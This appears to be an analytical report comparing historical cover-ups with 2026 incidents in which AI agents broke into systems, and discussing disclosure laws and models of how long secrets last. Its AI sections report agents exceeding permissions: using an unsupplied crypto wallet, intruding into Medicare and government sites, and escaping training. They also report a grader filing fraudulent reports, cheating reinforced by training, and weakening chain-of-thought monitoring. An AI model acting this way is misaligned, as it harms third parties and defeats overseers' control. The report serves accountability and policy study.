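In one case on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task. Its reasoning included doubts about whether it had permission, but it then treated the funds as effectively abandoned. Most of the delay came from OpenAI not looking, since it only discovered this in September. It published the case two to six weeks later, which is not unreasonable for a company that has to work out what happened, though it would be a long time if the wallet's owner was waiting to hear.

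OpenAI presumably noticed the remaining June incident sooner. If it noticed the incident when it happened, it knew for up to four months before telling the public, and nearly all of the delay came from not disclosing it. Forlini does not identify which of the four this was.

The Australian case falls between the two. An agent got into a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, and OpenAI found out in August. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after the discovery, and the public learned of it later that month. More of the delay came from OpenAI not looking for the intrusion than from its wait to report it, but the government could do nothing to protect the portal until OpenAI told it.

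Some disclosures also left out who had been affected. In one of the two October cases that OpenAI marked as critical, an agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI did not name the government, and it did not immediately answer when Forlini asked. The agency may have been told privately, but without a name, outsiders cannot check what data the agent took or how the agency learned of it.

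OpenAI also disclosed on 25 September that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*.

Failing to check for incidents can do more damage here than it did at Texas A&M, where a missed infection did not make the next one more likely. In *reinforcement learning*, a common training method, a model tries a task many times and learns from its scores, which usually come from an automated grader. If an agent cheats and the grader does not detect it, the agent scores well and becomes more likely to cheat again. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suggested in September that this had happened to the agents behind the Hugging Face attack.

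OpenAI's own evidence partly supports him. The company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model chiefly responsible for the attack and found that complex cheating had become more frequent as the run went on, and that training had then reinforced it. In the hospital case, the grader marked some of the agent's answers correct even though the agent had obtained the data without permission.

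On 6 October one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

The chain of thought may also become a poorer source of evidence. Nolan reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model, revealed about possible misbehaviour. If this decline continues, developers could take longer to find incidents even if they look just as hard.

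### How many incidents there were

The California Attorney General says OpenAI recently admitted to having "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". According to Infobae, only 27 of those cases were public when the state sued, so more than 53 were not.

| Date in 2026 | Number of incidents | Who gave the number |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September | 6 reports | OpenAI, with its new disclosure procedure |
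| Mid-October | 19 | OpenAI's disclosure page |
| 16 November | 27 made public | California's lawsuit |
| 16 November | More than 80 in all | OpenAI's admission to the state, according to the lawsuit |

OpenAI was adding old cases to the list as it found them or decided to publish them, so the list's growth does not mean that agents were misbehaving more often. It is also unclear what the figure of 80 includes, and some of the events could be minor ones that affected no one outside the company. The complaint is one side's account of a dispute, and "lost control" may be the state's phrase rather than OpenAI's.

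The number is still a reason to think that nondisclosure was more common than the public list suggests. OpenAI must have known about the other 53 or more cases to count them. It had told a state government that they existed, but the public learned the total only from the lawsuit. OpenAI also gave the state little detail. California had demanded documents on 30 September, and Infobae reports that OpenAI answered with a 14-page letter about events that were already public. According to the complaint, the company later supplied redacted copies of a few dozen messages and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about.

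OpenAI disputes that it was obstructive. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. He also complained that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer had found.

### Other developers

Pusateri was right that OpenAI's competitors had similar problems. KPBS reports that Meta and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both said their AI systems broke into places they should not have been. Google had an incident in May and confirmed it only after a press report.

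On 30 July, Anthropic announced that three of its models had broken into three organisations during wrongly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth hacking incident, Reuters reported. Anthropic also reported that visa forms had gone to a live government site. Officials who receive such a form may have no way of knowing that an AI model sent it.

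On this evidence, Anthropic was more willing than Google to tell the public, but its first announcement came nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's disclosure may have shortened Anthropic's detection lag by prompting it to search its own records. Anthropic may equally have found the breaches earlier and needed the time to investigate them.

The counts cannot show which developer has the safest agents, because a company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes the results will have a longer list than one that does neither. OpenAI has the worst public record, but it has also published a great deal about its failures, some of it before anyone forced it to.

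### What OpenAI changed before and after publicity

OpenAI made at least one change before any publicity. On 20 July it reported that a model designed for long tasks had misbehaved while staff were using it internally. By then it had paused that deployment and built new safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised the pause and the detailed report, but thought the new safeguards left the underlying problem unsolved because the model would still get round its instructions to finish a task. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a post by an engineer who specialises in testing chips and self-driving cars, called this report and the next day's announcement about Hugging Face "unusually candid".

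This case counts against (a), the claim that nobody reformed anything while the matter was secret. The report came out on the day OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face, but the company must have started the pause and the new safeguards earlier. The server repair in early July also came before the matter was public, but it is a poor example of reform because the team dealt with only part of the problem and the agents were back within days.

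Most of the other changes came later.

| Change at OpenAI | Date in 2026 | What was public by then |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in the internal use of a misbehaving model | By 20 July | Nothing about this model |
| Pause in reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Announced 18 August | OpenAI's role at Hugging Face, for four weeks |
| Compulsory monitoring of reasoning in training and tests that involve agents | By 26 August | The same, for five weeks |
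| Procedure and page for disclosing misalignment | 16 September | The wiki incident, for 12 days |
| Wider pause in training and testing the most capable models | 25 September | The contacts with US government websites, disclosed the same day |
| No live internet access in training or tests | By mid-October | More than a dozen incidents |
| Access for four outside evaluators | 16 November | 27 incidents |

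The changes of July and August fit (b), the claim that disclosure causes reform, but they do not show that disclosure was the cause. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack the day after discovering it, so it had almost no time to act, or fail to act, before the public knew. An attack on another company would also have given it strong reasons to improve its controls even if the public had never learned of the attack.

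The changes addressed the faults behind the attack. OpenAI locked away the model chiefly responsible and began to build more isolated test environments. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests where models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop and say so when a task is impossible. In its own tests, adding the instructions and software used with the public version of ChatGPT could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them.

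The pauses were short. OpenAI said in its post of 26 August that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but it restarted the run two days later, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Another agent escaped during training on 20 September, which suggests that the August measures had not been enough. OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September. California says this pause lasted five days and work had resumed by 1 October. OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Five days may have been enough to add some, but outsiders could not check whether it had.

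The best support for (b) is how OpenAI now discloses incidents to the public. Before Reuters wrote about the wiki, OpenAI had no separate procedure for disclosing misalignment. In its response to the story, it said it was developing one, which it published within two weeks. OpenAI may have started this work after the July attack, but given the timing, the exposure of the wiki probably at least sped it up. OpenAI's practice changed too, since in October it continued to add cases to the page that no newspaper had found. Disclosure remained voluntary, though, and the company still decided what went on the page.

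### Independent investigators

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack soon after it happened. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour and published their own report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. The security firm CrowdStrike advised on OpenAI's inquiry.

In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The lawsuit is unlikely to have caused this, because four such agreements must have taken some time to negotiate.

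ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* overstates when it describes the company as admitting that political pressure had forced it to act. OpenAI said the work supported its commitments under a non-binding White House accord it had signed. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks nobody was forcing the company to act. He welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, because each organisation gets the access OpenAI considers necessary for its study rather than an employee's access.

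METR's part is the most relevant to the incidents of 2026 because METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the cheating behind the Hugging Face attack seems to have grown during that kind of training. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether training has encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect it.

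Apollo's terms leave OpenAI some control over what the public learns. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

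## How the six cases compare

The table compares the six cases. The interval is a range where a case involved several secrets or the public learned of one secret in stages.

| Case | What was hidden | From whom | Concealment interval | Exposure route | Reform before disclosure | Reform after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, 1961 | How close a hydrogen bomb came to exploding | The public, and apparently Congress | 22 to 52 years | A former defence secretary's statement, then a records request | Stricter safety standards and a new electrical design, which reached few of the bombs already in service | None known |
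| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | The escape of anthrax from a military institute | Residents, local doctors and other governments | 13 years | The collapse of the Soviet Union | None known until a ban six weeks before the admission | An agreement on foreign visits, which never covered the military sites |
| Texas A&M, 2006 | One infection and three probable exposures | The CDC and the public | 12 and 14 months | A watchdog group's records requests | One changed procedure at most | Repairs that the CDC required before the laboratory could reopen |
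| Boeing, 2012 | An alarming simulator test, the growing power of MCAS and a faulty alert | Pilots, airlines and, at least in part, the FAA | Up to 21 months for the alert, almost seven years for the test | Two crashes and the investigations that followed | None that reached an aircraft in service | New software, simulator training and the 2020 law |
| Facebook, 2019 | Research on Instagram and teenagers | Congress and the public | 18 to 22 months | An employee who copied documents | Small, mostly optional changes to the app | Stricter settings after three years, court-ordered limits after almost five |
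| AI agents, 2026 | Break-ins and other unauthorised actions | The organisations affected, governments and the public | One day to about four months, where known | A victim, the press, a lawsuit and the developers themselves | A pause and new safeguards for one model | Compulsory monitoring, a disclosure procedure and outside evaluators |

### How the secrets came out

Regulators seldom found a secret without help. CDC inspectors found Texas A&M's Q fever results only after a watchdog group's requests pushed the university to report its other case. The FAA had some of the information about MCAS but did not put it together. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found a similar pattern in reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Detection depended more on employees, the media and industry regulators than on investors, auditors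 and the Securities and Exchange Commission. People were significantly more likely to blow the whistle if they had access to information or could earn a reward. Reputation was generally a weak motive, except for journalists in large cases.

Asking an organisation directly did not work either. GAO investigators asked Texas A&M's officials about exposures in 2006, and nobody mentioned any. Meselson questioned the Soviet doctors for four days in 1986 and got a false account. Facebook answered two senators in 2021 but sent them none of its studies. In 2026 OpenAI refused to tell two members of Congress about similar cases, according to one of them. These cases overstate how often asking fails, because an organisation that answers honestly is no longer concealing anything and so does not appear in a history of cover-ups. Investigators who could demand files did much better. The House committee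 found the simulator test in Boeing's records, and the states' lawsuit uncovered Meta's Project Mercury.

Records requests and insiders also produced documents. A records request needs a law, a written record and somebody who thinks to ask for it. Such laws generally apply to public bodies, so requests obtained documents from a state university within months and from the Pentagon's bomb laboratories after half a century, but nobody could have used one to get documents from Facebook. An insider can take documents from a private company, as Frances Haugen did, but only if the company lets enough of its staff see them.

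Proof mattered more than being first with the story. An émigré publication had roughly the right account of Sverdlovsk within a year, and a popular account of the Goldsboro near miss appeared in the 1960s, but officials denied both and kept the secrets. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) gives another example. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the company was giving the US National Security Agency (NSA) access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward with information. The press reported some of this and Congress took an interest, but little happened until Edward Snowden, a contractor, produced documents in 2013.

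A change of regime and a visible disaster are the two means of exposure that nobody can plan. The collapse of the Soviet Union removed the people who had most reason to keep the secret and opened the city to investigators. The two MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, forced Boeing to disclose its files.

### What went with a short interval

OpenAI concealed its part in the Hugging Face attack for only one day, the shortest time of the six cases. The victim was another company with its own security team, and it had already announced the break-in. OpenAI could not have kept the event secret, and it risked a worse scandal if someone else traced the agents to it first.

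An incident can stay hidden even when it has an outside victim. An OpenAI agent first broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026, and nothing suggests that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed. OpenAI told the agency 84 days later, in an email to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI had found the intrusion in August and said it spent the time until the email "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports.

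The agency took another five days to tell Australia's cyber security centre. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing delays and worries in Canberra. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public before the end of September, when he announced it at the United Nations in New York. The government had good reasons to disclose the breach because it was the victim.

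OpenAI's disclosure procedure puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, although the company intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible. The delay can protect a victim whose system is still vulnerable, but it also means that the public may wait longest for a full account of these cases.

At least 66 outsiders died at Sverdlovsk, and animals fell sick along a line 50 kilometres long. The deaths revealed the event, but its cause stayed secret for 13 years. Newspapers reported the Goldsboro crash that evening, but the state of the bomb's switches stayed in a classified report. Victims and wreckage seem to shorten the time an event stays hidden, but they have much less effect on how long its cause or severity does. Outsiders can usually establish those only with documents or access to the site.

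How long a secret lasted may also depend on who kept it. The two governments kept their secrets longest, and they could classify documents, seize hospital records or imprison people who talked. However, these are also the two oldest cases, and a secret that began in 2026 could not yet have lasted 13 years. Both also involved weapons, so the long intervals could reflect the subject, the period or who kept the secret.

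Six cases are too few to separate these explanations. Even if the keeper made no difference, two cases picked in advance would take the top two places by chance in one of every 15 orderings. Testing five unrelated features this way would produce at least one such match by chance about 29 per cent of the time. The pattern across the cases is not strong, but the advantage of an outside victim is easier to believe than the other explanations because the mechanism is visible in the Hugging Face case.

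### Secrets that never came out

The six secrets lasted about 12 and a half years on average, counting the longest interval in each case. Without Goldsboro, the average falls below five years. Neither average is a good guide to how long organisations keep secrets, because both necessarily exclude secrets that never came out.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 100 organisations each hide an accident in the same year. Fifty of the accidents are easy to uncover, with a 20 per cent chance of exposure each year, and stay hidden for five years on average. The other fifty are hard to uncover, with a 1 per cent chance each year, and stay hidden for 100 years on average. The average for all 100 is 52.5 years. A historian who looks back after 20 years will know of about 59 cases, 49 of them from the easy group, and will calculate an average of less than six years. That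 figure is too low because it leaves out the 41 accidents that are still hidden.

The distortion does not always run in this direction. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, studied the same problem for cartels, which are secret agreements between companies to fix prices. In their model, a cartel ends when it collapses by itself, with probability λ each year, or when the authorities discover it, with probability ρ each year. If every cartel faces the same two probabilities, the average cartel lasts 1/(λ + ρ − λρ) years, or about 5.3 years when both probabilities are 10 per cent. The cartels that the authorities discover then last as long on average as the others, because each year the authorities catch the same share of surviving cartels of every age.

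The average is biased only when cartels differ from one another. If some are easier to discover, they end sooner and are overrepresented in the sample, so the known cases understate how long cartels last. If some are more likely to collapse, they tend to end before anyone discovers them, and the known cases overstate duration. The error was below 20 per cent in most of the combinations that Harrington and Wei simulated, but it reached about 34 per cent in one.

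A concealed accident can also "collapse" without discovery, for instance when an engineer fixes the fault and forgets it, or when the last people who knew about it die. Many minor near misses probably end this way within months, and leaving them out raises the average duration of the known cases. Serious secrets probably differ more in how easily outsiders can find them, from an attack on another company to a memorandum in a classified archive, so for these the average of the known cases is more likely to be too low. The error could also be much larger than it was for the simulated cartels. The cartel model assumes that cartels have always been forming, so even long-lived ones have had time to be discovered, whereas the historian in the example looks back after only 20 years.

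Harrington and Wei also point out that known cases cannot show how many cartels escape discovery. Other researchers had made the common mistake of estimating from these cases that the authorities catch about 15 per cent of cartels each year. The data give only the yearly chance that a cartel ends, by collapse or by discovery, so 15 per cent is the most that the yearly chance of discovery could be. The share that is never discovered could be anywhere from almost none to almost all. Likewise, however carefully historians date the exposed accidents, the dates alone cannot show how many others there were.

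### A model of how long a secret lasts

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to calculate how long a secret can last from the number of people who know it. He wanted to show that popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, would require too many people to keep the secret. His formula can equally describe a concealed accident.

Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has the same small chance p of giving it away in any year, on purpose or by mistake. One person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p. If they act independently, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak in a year, written φ, is therefore:

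φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes then treats φ as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that a single leak exposes the secret. If leaks come at random and at a steady rate, the chance of having none in t years is exp(−φt), where exp is the exponential function. The chance L that the secret has come out by year t is whatever remains:

L(t) = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

His value for p is about 4.1 in a million. With 1,000 people, φ is 0.0041, or roughly one leak every 245 years. The chance of exposure is about 4 per cent in 10 years and 19 per cent in 52 years. On these figures, 1,000 people would have had about a four in five chance of keeping the Goldsboro assessment secret for the 52 years it stayed hidden.

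For groups of this size, φ is almost equal to N times p, so the risk depends only on the number of people multiplied by the number of years. A thousand people who keep a secret for ten years run the same risk as a hundred people who keep it for a hundred years.

To estimate p, Grimes used three American scandals that insiders had exposed:

- the NSA's surveillance of internet users, which Snowden revealed after about six years, with 30,000 staff;
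- the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after penicillin was known to cure it, with 6,700 staff;
- faulty forensic work at the FBI, which lasted six years after the bureau learned of the problems, with 500 staff.

Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each scandal broke, and solved the formula for p. The NSA and Tuskegee cases gave values of 4.09 and 4.20 in a million. The FBI case gave 245 in a million, about 60 times as high. He used the lowest value because it was the most favorable to the conspirators.

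The table shows how much depends on that choice.

| People who know | Lowest p: exposed in 10 years | Lowest p: exposed in 52 years | Highest p: exposed in 10 years | Highest p: exposed in 52 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% | 2% | 22% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 19% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 33% | 88% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A secret shared by 1,000 people will probably last half a century at the lowest value and come out within a few years at the highest. The model therefore cannot predict how long a particular accident will stay hidden, but it does show how quickly the risk of exposure grows with the number of people.

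The original paper also contained a mathematical error, which a reader spotted within three days. In his formula for a group that shrinks as its members die, Grimes had multiplied the number of years by the leak rate in the final year, when few people were left. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that the resulting curves showed the chance of exposure rising and later falling, which is impossible because a secret stays exposed once it is out. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the product with an integral, which adds up the risk year by year. The formula for a constant number of people was correct, so the figures above still hold.

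The error matters for a single event like Goldsboro if nobody new learns the secret. For 1,000 people who know it, with an average age of 40 and the death rates Grimes assumed, the faulty formula gives about a 1 per cent chance of exposure in 52 years, and the corrected one gives about 13 per cent. But each generation of weapons engineers could read the Goldsboro files, so it is probably more accurate to assume that the number of people who know stays constant.

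Because φ can never exceed 1, the formula gives any secret at least a 5 per cent chance of lasting three years, even if a whole country knows it. This hardly affects the estimates for groups of a few thousand people or fewer.

### What the model leaves out

Grimes fitted p to secrets that came out, so it may overstate how likely people are to talk. He admits this but thinks his other choices outweigh it. He assumed that each agency's entire staff knew the secret, which lowers p. If only 1,000 of the NSA's 30,000 staff had known about the surveillance, p would have been 30 times higher. Nobody knows which of these two opposing errors is larger.

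Three examples are also very few. In the discussion below the paper, Martin Robbins objected that no one could derive a general value from three estimates when one was more than 50 times the others. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had conservatively used the lowest. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), used the corrected formula but the same leak rate, so it adds no evidence about p.

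Hagen disputes the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, had tried repeatedly before he succeeded, and a group of Black professionals had written to two major newspapers without result. The early reports on Sverdlovsk and Goldsboro support this objection. A secret that can survive several leaks will last longer than the formula predicts.

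He also repeats an objection by another critic, Dentith, that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. They worked for the agencies but discovered the wrongdoing rather than taking part in it. Haugen, likewise, had worked on political misinformation, not on the research about teenagers. N should therefore include everyone who could find the secret, which may be many more people than are keeping it. Hagen thinks this number is usually too vague to measure.

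The model's most important limitation for accidents is that it covers only leaks from inside. Grimes acknowledges this and adds that outsiders could only make exposure more likely. If 20 people knew about the infection at Texas A&M, the chance of a leak within a year is about one in 12,000 under the formula, but the infection came out because somebody asked for the records. Victims, crashes and courts also account for much of the exposure in the other cases, so a company that relied on the formula to judge its own secrets would be badly overconfident.

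The model is more useful for comparing two ways of storing the same secret. Even with the lowest p, a study that 50,000 employees can read has about a 29 per cent chance of leaking within 22 months. Restricting it to 500 people reduces that chance to below half a per cent. The headcounts are invented, but they illustrate why Meta's tighter control of sensitive research after 2021 makes another insider leak much less likely, whatever the true value of p.

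### The two claims

The common belief about cover-ups combines two claims: (a) nobody reformed anything while the matter was secret, and (b) disclosure caused the reform that followed. The cases fall into four groups, and several belong in more than one:

- Reform came under secrecy after Goldsboro, and on a much smaller scale at Facebook and OpenAI.
- Reform followed disclosure at Texas A&M within months, at OpenAI within weeks, and at Meta mostly after three to five years.
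- Disclosure brought little reform in the case of the Goldsboro memorandum in 2013, and again when Boeing told airlines about MCAS in November 2018. At Sverdlovsk, military officials returned to denial.
- Reform came only after deaths at Boeing, where the first crash led to work on new software and the second to the grounding, the redesign and the law.

Claim (a) is false as a general statement because, after Goldsboro, the Pentagon and Sandia rewrote their safety rules decades before the public could read the memorandum. OpenAI's pause of a misbehaving model is a more recent exception, but a weaker one, because the company published the case soon afterward.

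Organisations that hid a danger rarely removed it completely before the secret came out. The Air Force kept flying armed bombers for seven years after Goldsboro, and the new safety design was slow to reach bombs in service. Texas A&M's laboratories were still in disorder more than a year after the infection. Boeing postponed the repair of its alert to a date that fell after the first crash.

The selection effect may partly explain even this version. An organisation that hides a fault and then repairs it properly prevents the accident that might have exposed it. Had Boeing quietly corrected MCAS in 2017, there would probably have been no crashes or investigation, and nobody outside the company would have had reason to read about a 2012 simulator test. Unrepaired faults are more likely to end in disaster and so become famous. Successful secret reforms are therefore under-represented among exposed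 cover-ups. Nobody knows how many there are, and companies that claim to have made them cannot expect outsiders to take their word for it.

Claim (b) is true in some cases and false in others. Texas A&M supports it best, because the CDC would not let the laboratory reopen until it had made specific repairs. OpenAI's disclosure procedure and the states' investigation of Meta also soon followed press reports. But the Goldsboro memorandum changed nothing in 2013, and Russia banned its weapons programme before it admitted the leak.

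These outcomes suggest that exposure leads to change under two conditions. First, the danger must still exist. The Goldsboro bombs had been gone for decades by 2013, whereas Texas A&M's laboratories were open and Instagram was in daily use. Second, somebody outside the organisation must be able to stop the activity. The CDC could close a laboratory by letter, but nobody had similar power over Instagram, so the states had to sue, which took years.

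Both conditions held when Boeing told airlines about MCAS in November 2018, but the aircraft kept flying, so the conditions are not sufficient. Boeing left the simulator test out of what it told them, and what an organisation discloses can matter as much as whether it discloses anything. This explanation was formed after the fact from very few cases, so it would need testing on others.

### Disclosure and harm

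When a disaster exposed the secret, as at Boeing, the reform that followed could have been a response to the deaths, the information or both. To tell which mattered, we need cases in which people learned of a danger that had done little harm, and cases in which officials knew of great harm but the public did not.

Sverdlovsk is the clearest example of harm without disclosure. Soviet leaders knew that the institute had killed dozens of people, and the known result was a bigger plant in a more remote place. This suggests that deaths alone need not lead to reform, at least in a dictatorship that could keep the cause of death from the victims' families. An elected government or a company open to lawsuits might behave differently.

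Two incidents at Texas A&M allow a closer comparison. The *Brucella* infection made a worker seriously ill, and after it became public in April 2007, the CDC stopped the university's work on *Brucella*. The Q fever exposures made nobody ill, yet the CDC suspended all the laboratory's work on dangerous agents within days of the exposures becoming public in late June. Its inspectors had already found test results indicating the exposures two months earlier, in April. The harm had not grown since then, so the most obvious change was the publicity. Publicity may not fully explain the suspension, because the CDC could have been waiting for paperwork and may also have treated a second unreported case more seriously than a first.

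The Pentagon took a nuclear missile off its alert bombers in 1990 although no accident had happened, which also suggests that disclosure prompted the change. Australia's response to the Medicare breach is a weaker example. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The government still set up a taskforce, whose findings will inform its planned legislation on AI standards, according to Tom's Hardware. The example is weaker because a taskforce is not yet a reform, and because the foreign company's delay in reporting the intrusion seems to have angered ministers at least as much as the intrusion itself.

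However, the MAX was grounded only after a second crash, and the US military ended airborne alert flights with nuclear weapons after the accidents at Palomares and Thule, having continued them despite its secret knowledge of Goldsboro. Visible harm seems to matter more than disclosure when the reform is a major one, such as grounding a fleet or ending a military practice. Disclosure alone has worked better for smaller or narrower changes, such as closing one laboratory, unloading one type of missile or adding a page of incident reports.

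The content of a reform can also help tell the two apart. The deaths can explain why Congress passed the 2020 law, but Boeing's documents better explain what the law required manufacturers to disclose.

A stronger test would compare accidents that did similar harm but received different publicity. Historians can seldom find such pairs, because the worst accidents usually attract the most attention. A rule that made all incidents public from a fixed date would allow this comparison. Incidents shortly before and after that date should be about equally serious, so if organisations fixed the problems behind the later ones faster or more thoroughly, publicity would be the most likely reason. Researchers would also need access to records of the earlier incidents, including unpublished ones.

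## Rules that bring incidents out without a leak

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while descending towards Washington's Dulles airport, and all 92 people on board died. A controller had cleared it to approach when it was still 44 miles from the airport. The crew thought this meant they could safely descend to 1,800 feet, but that altitude applied only to a later part of the approach. Pilots and controllers had different ideas about who was responsible for keeping an aircraft above the hills before it reached that part.

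The investigation found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported it to a safety programme inside the company, and United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA. United had no regular way of telling other airlines about near misses, and it doesn't seem to have hidden this one on purpose.

Since 1976, American aviation has had a system for collecting reports of near misses without waiting for a leak, a records request, a victim or a disaster to expose them.

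### How aviation collects near misses

The FAA made a first attempt in 1975, when it promised that most people who reported their own mistakes would escape punishment. Pilots were wary of it because the FAA could also suspend their licences. The agency therefore asked NASA, the space agency, which had no power over pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. It works in four steps:

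1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant sends NASA an account of what went wrong, with a name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. Analysts read the report and may telephone the writer. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it.
3. NASA removes anything that could identify the writer and returns the strip with a date stamp, as proof that the writer filed a report.
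4. NASA adds many of the anonymous reports to a public database and discusses some of them in a monthly newsletter.

FAA rules forbid the agency to use reports sent to NASA to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it records the violation but does not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided that the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

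Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, and the board publishes its findings. Much of what happened in near misses is also published, but the identity of the person who reported them is withheld.

NASA has received more than two million reports and says that it has never revealed a writer's identity. This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes under these terms. It is harder to show that the reports prevent accidents. Airliners now fly into mountains much less often than in 1974, but that may be partly because the FAA ordered airlines, within weeks of the TWA crash, to install devices that warn of approaching ground, and later clarified the rules on approach clearances. The number of reports doesn't show whether they prevent accidents either, because reporting is voluntary and a pilot who fears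 punishment has an extra reason to file.

The reporting system does not ensure that anyone acts on a warning. It collected and published one about the 737 MAX, but nobody with the power to ground the aircraft had acted on it when The Dallas Morning News found the reports in the public database after the second crash. In November 2018, between the two crashes, an American captain had used the system to complain that the aircraft's manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Two other crews had described the nose dropping soon after they switched on the autopilot. MCAS does not work while the autopilot is on, so those events probably had a different cause, but the complaint about the manual was correct.

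### What AI developers must report

Three American states require companies that train the most capable AI models, known as *frontier developers*, to report a "critical safety incident". All three use essentially the same definition. In the text of California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury;
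- a *catastrophic risk* materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

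The European Union's AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

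| Law | Deadline for the first report | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, under the Code of Practice | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

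The American deadlines differ in length and in what triggers them. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York's 72 hours also begin if a company reasonably believes that one has occurred, a change that legislators won from the governor, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). A company in New York therefore can't delay its report by waiting until it is certain.

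The state fines are small for large developers. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. It counts a developer as large if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum fine per violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no fine for them. New York allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

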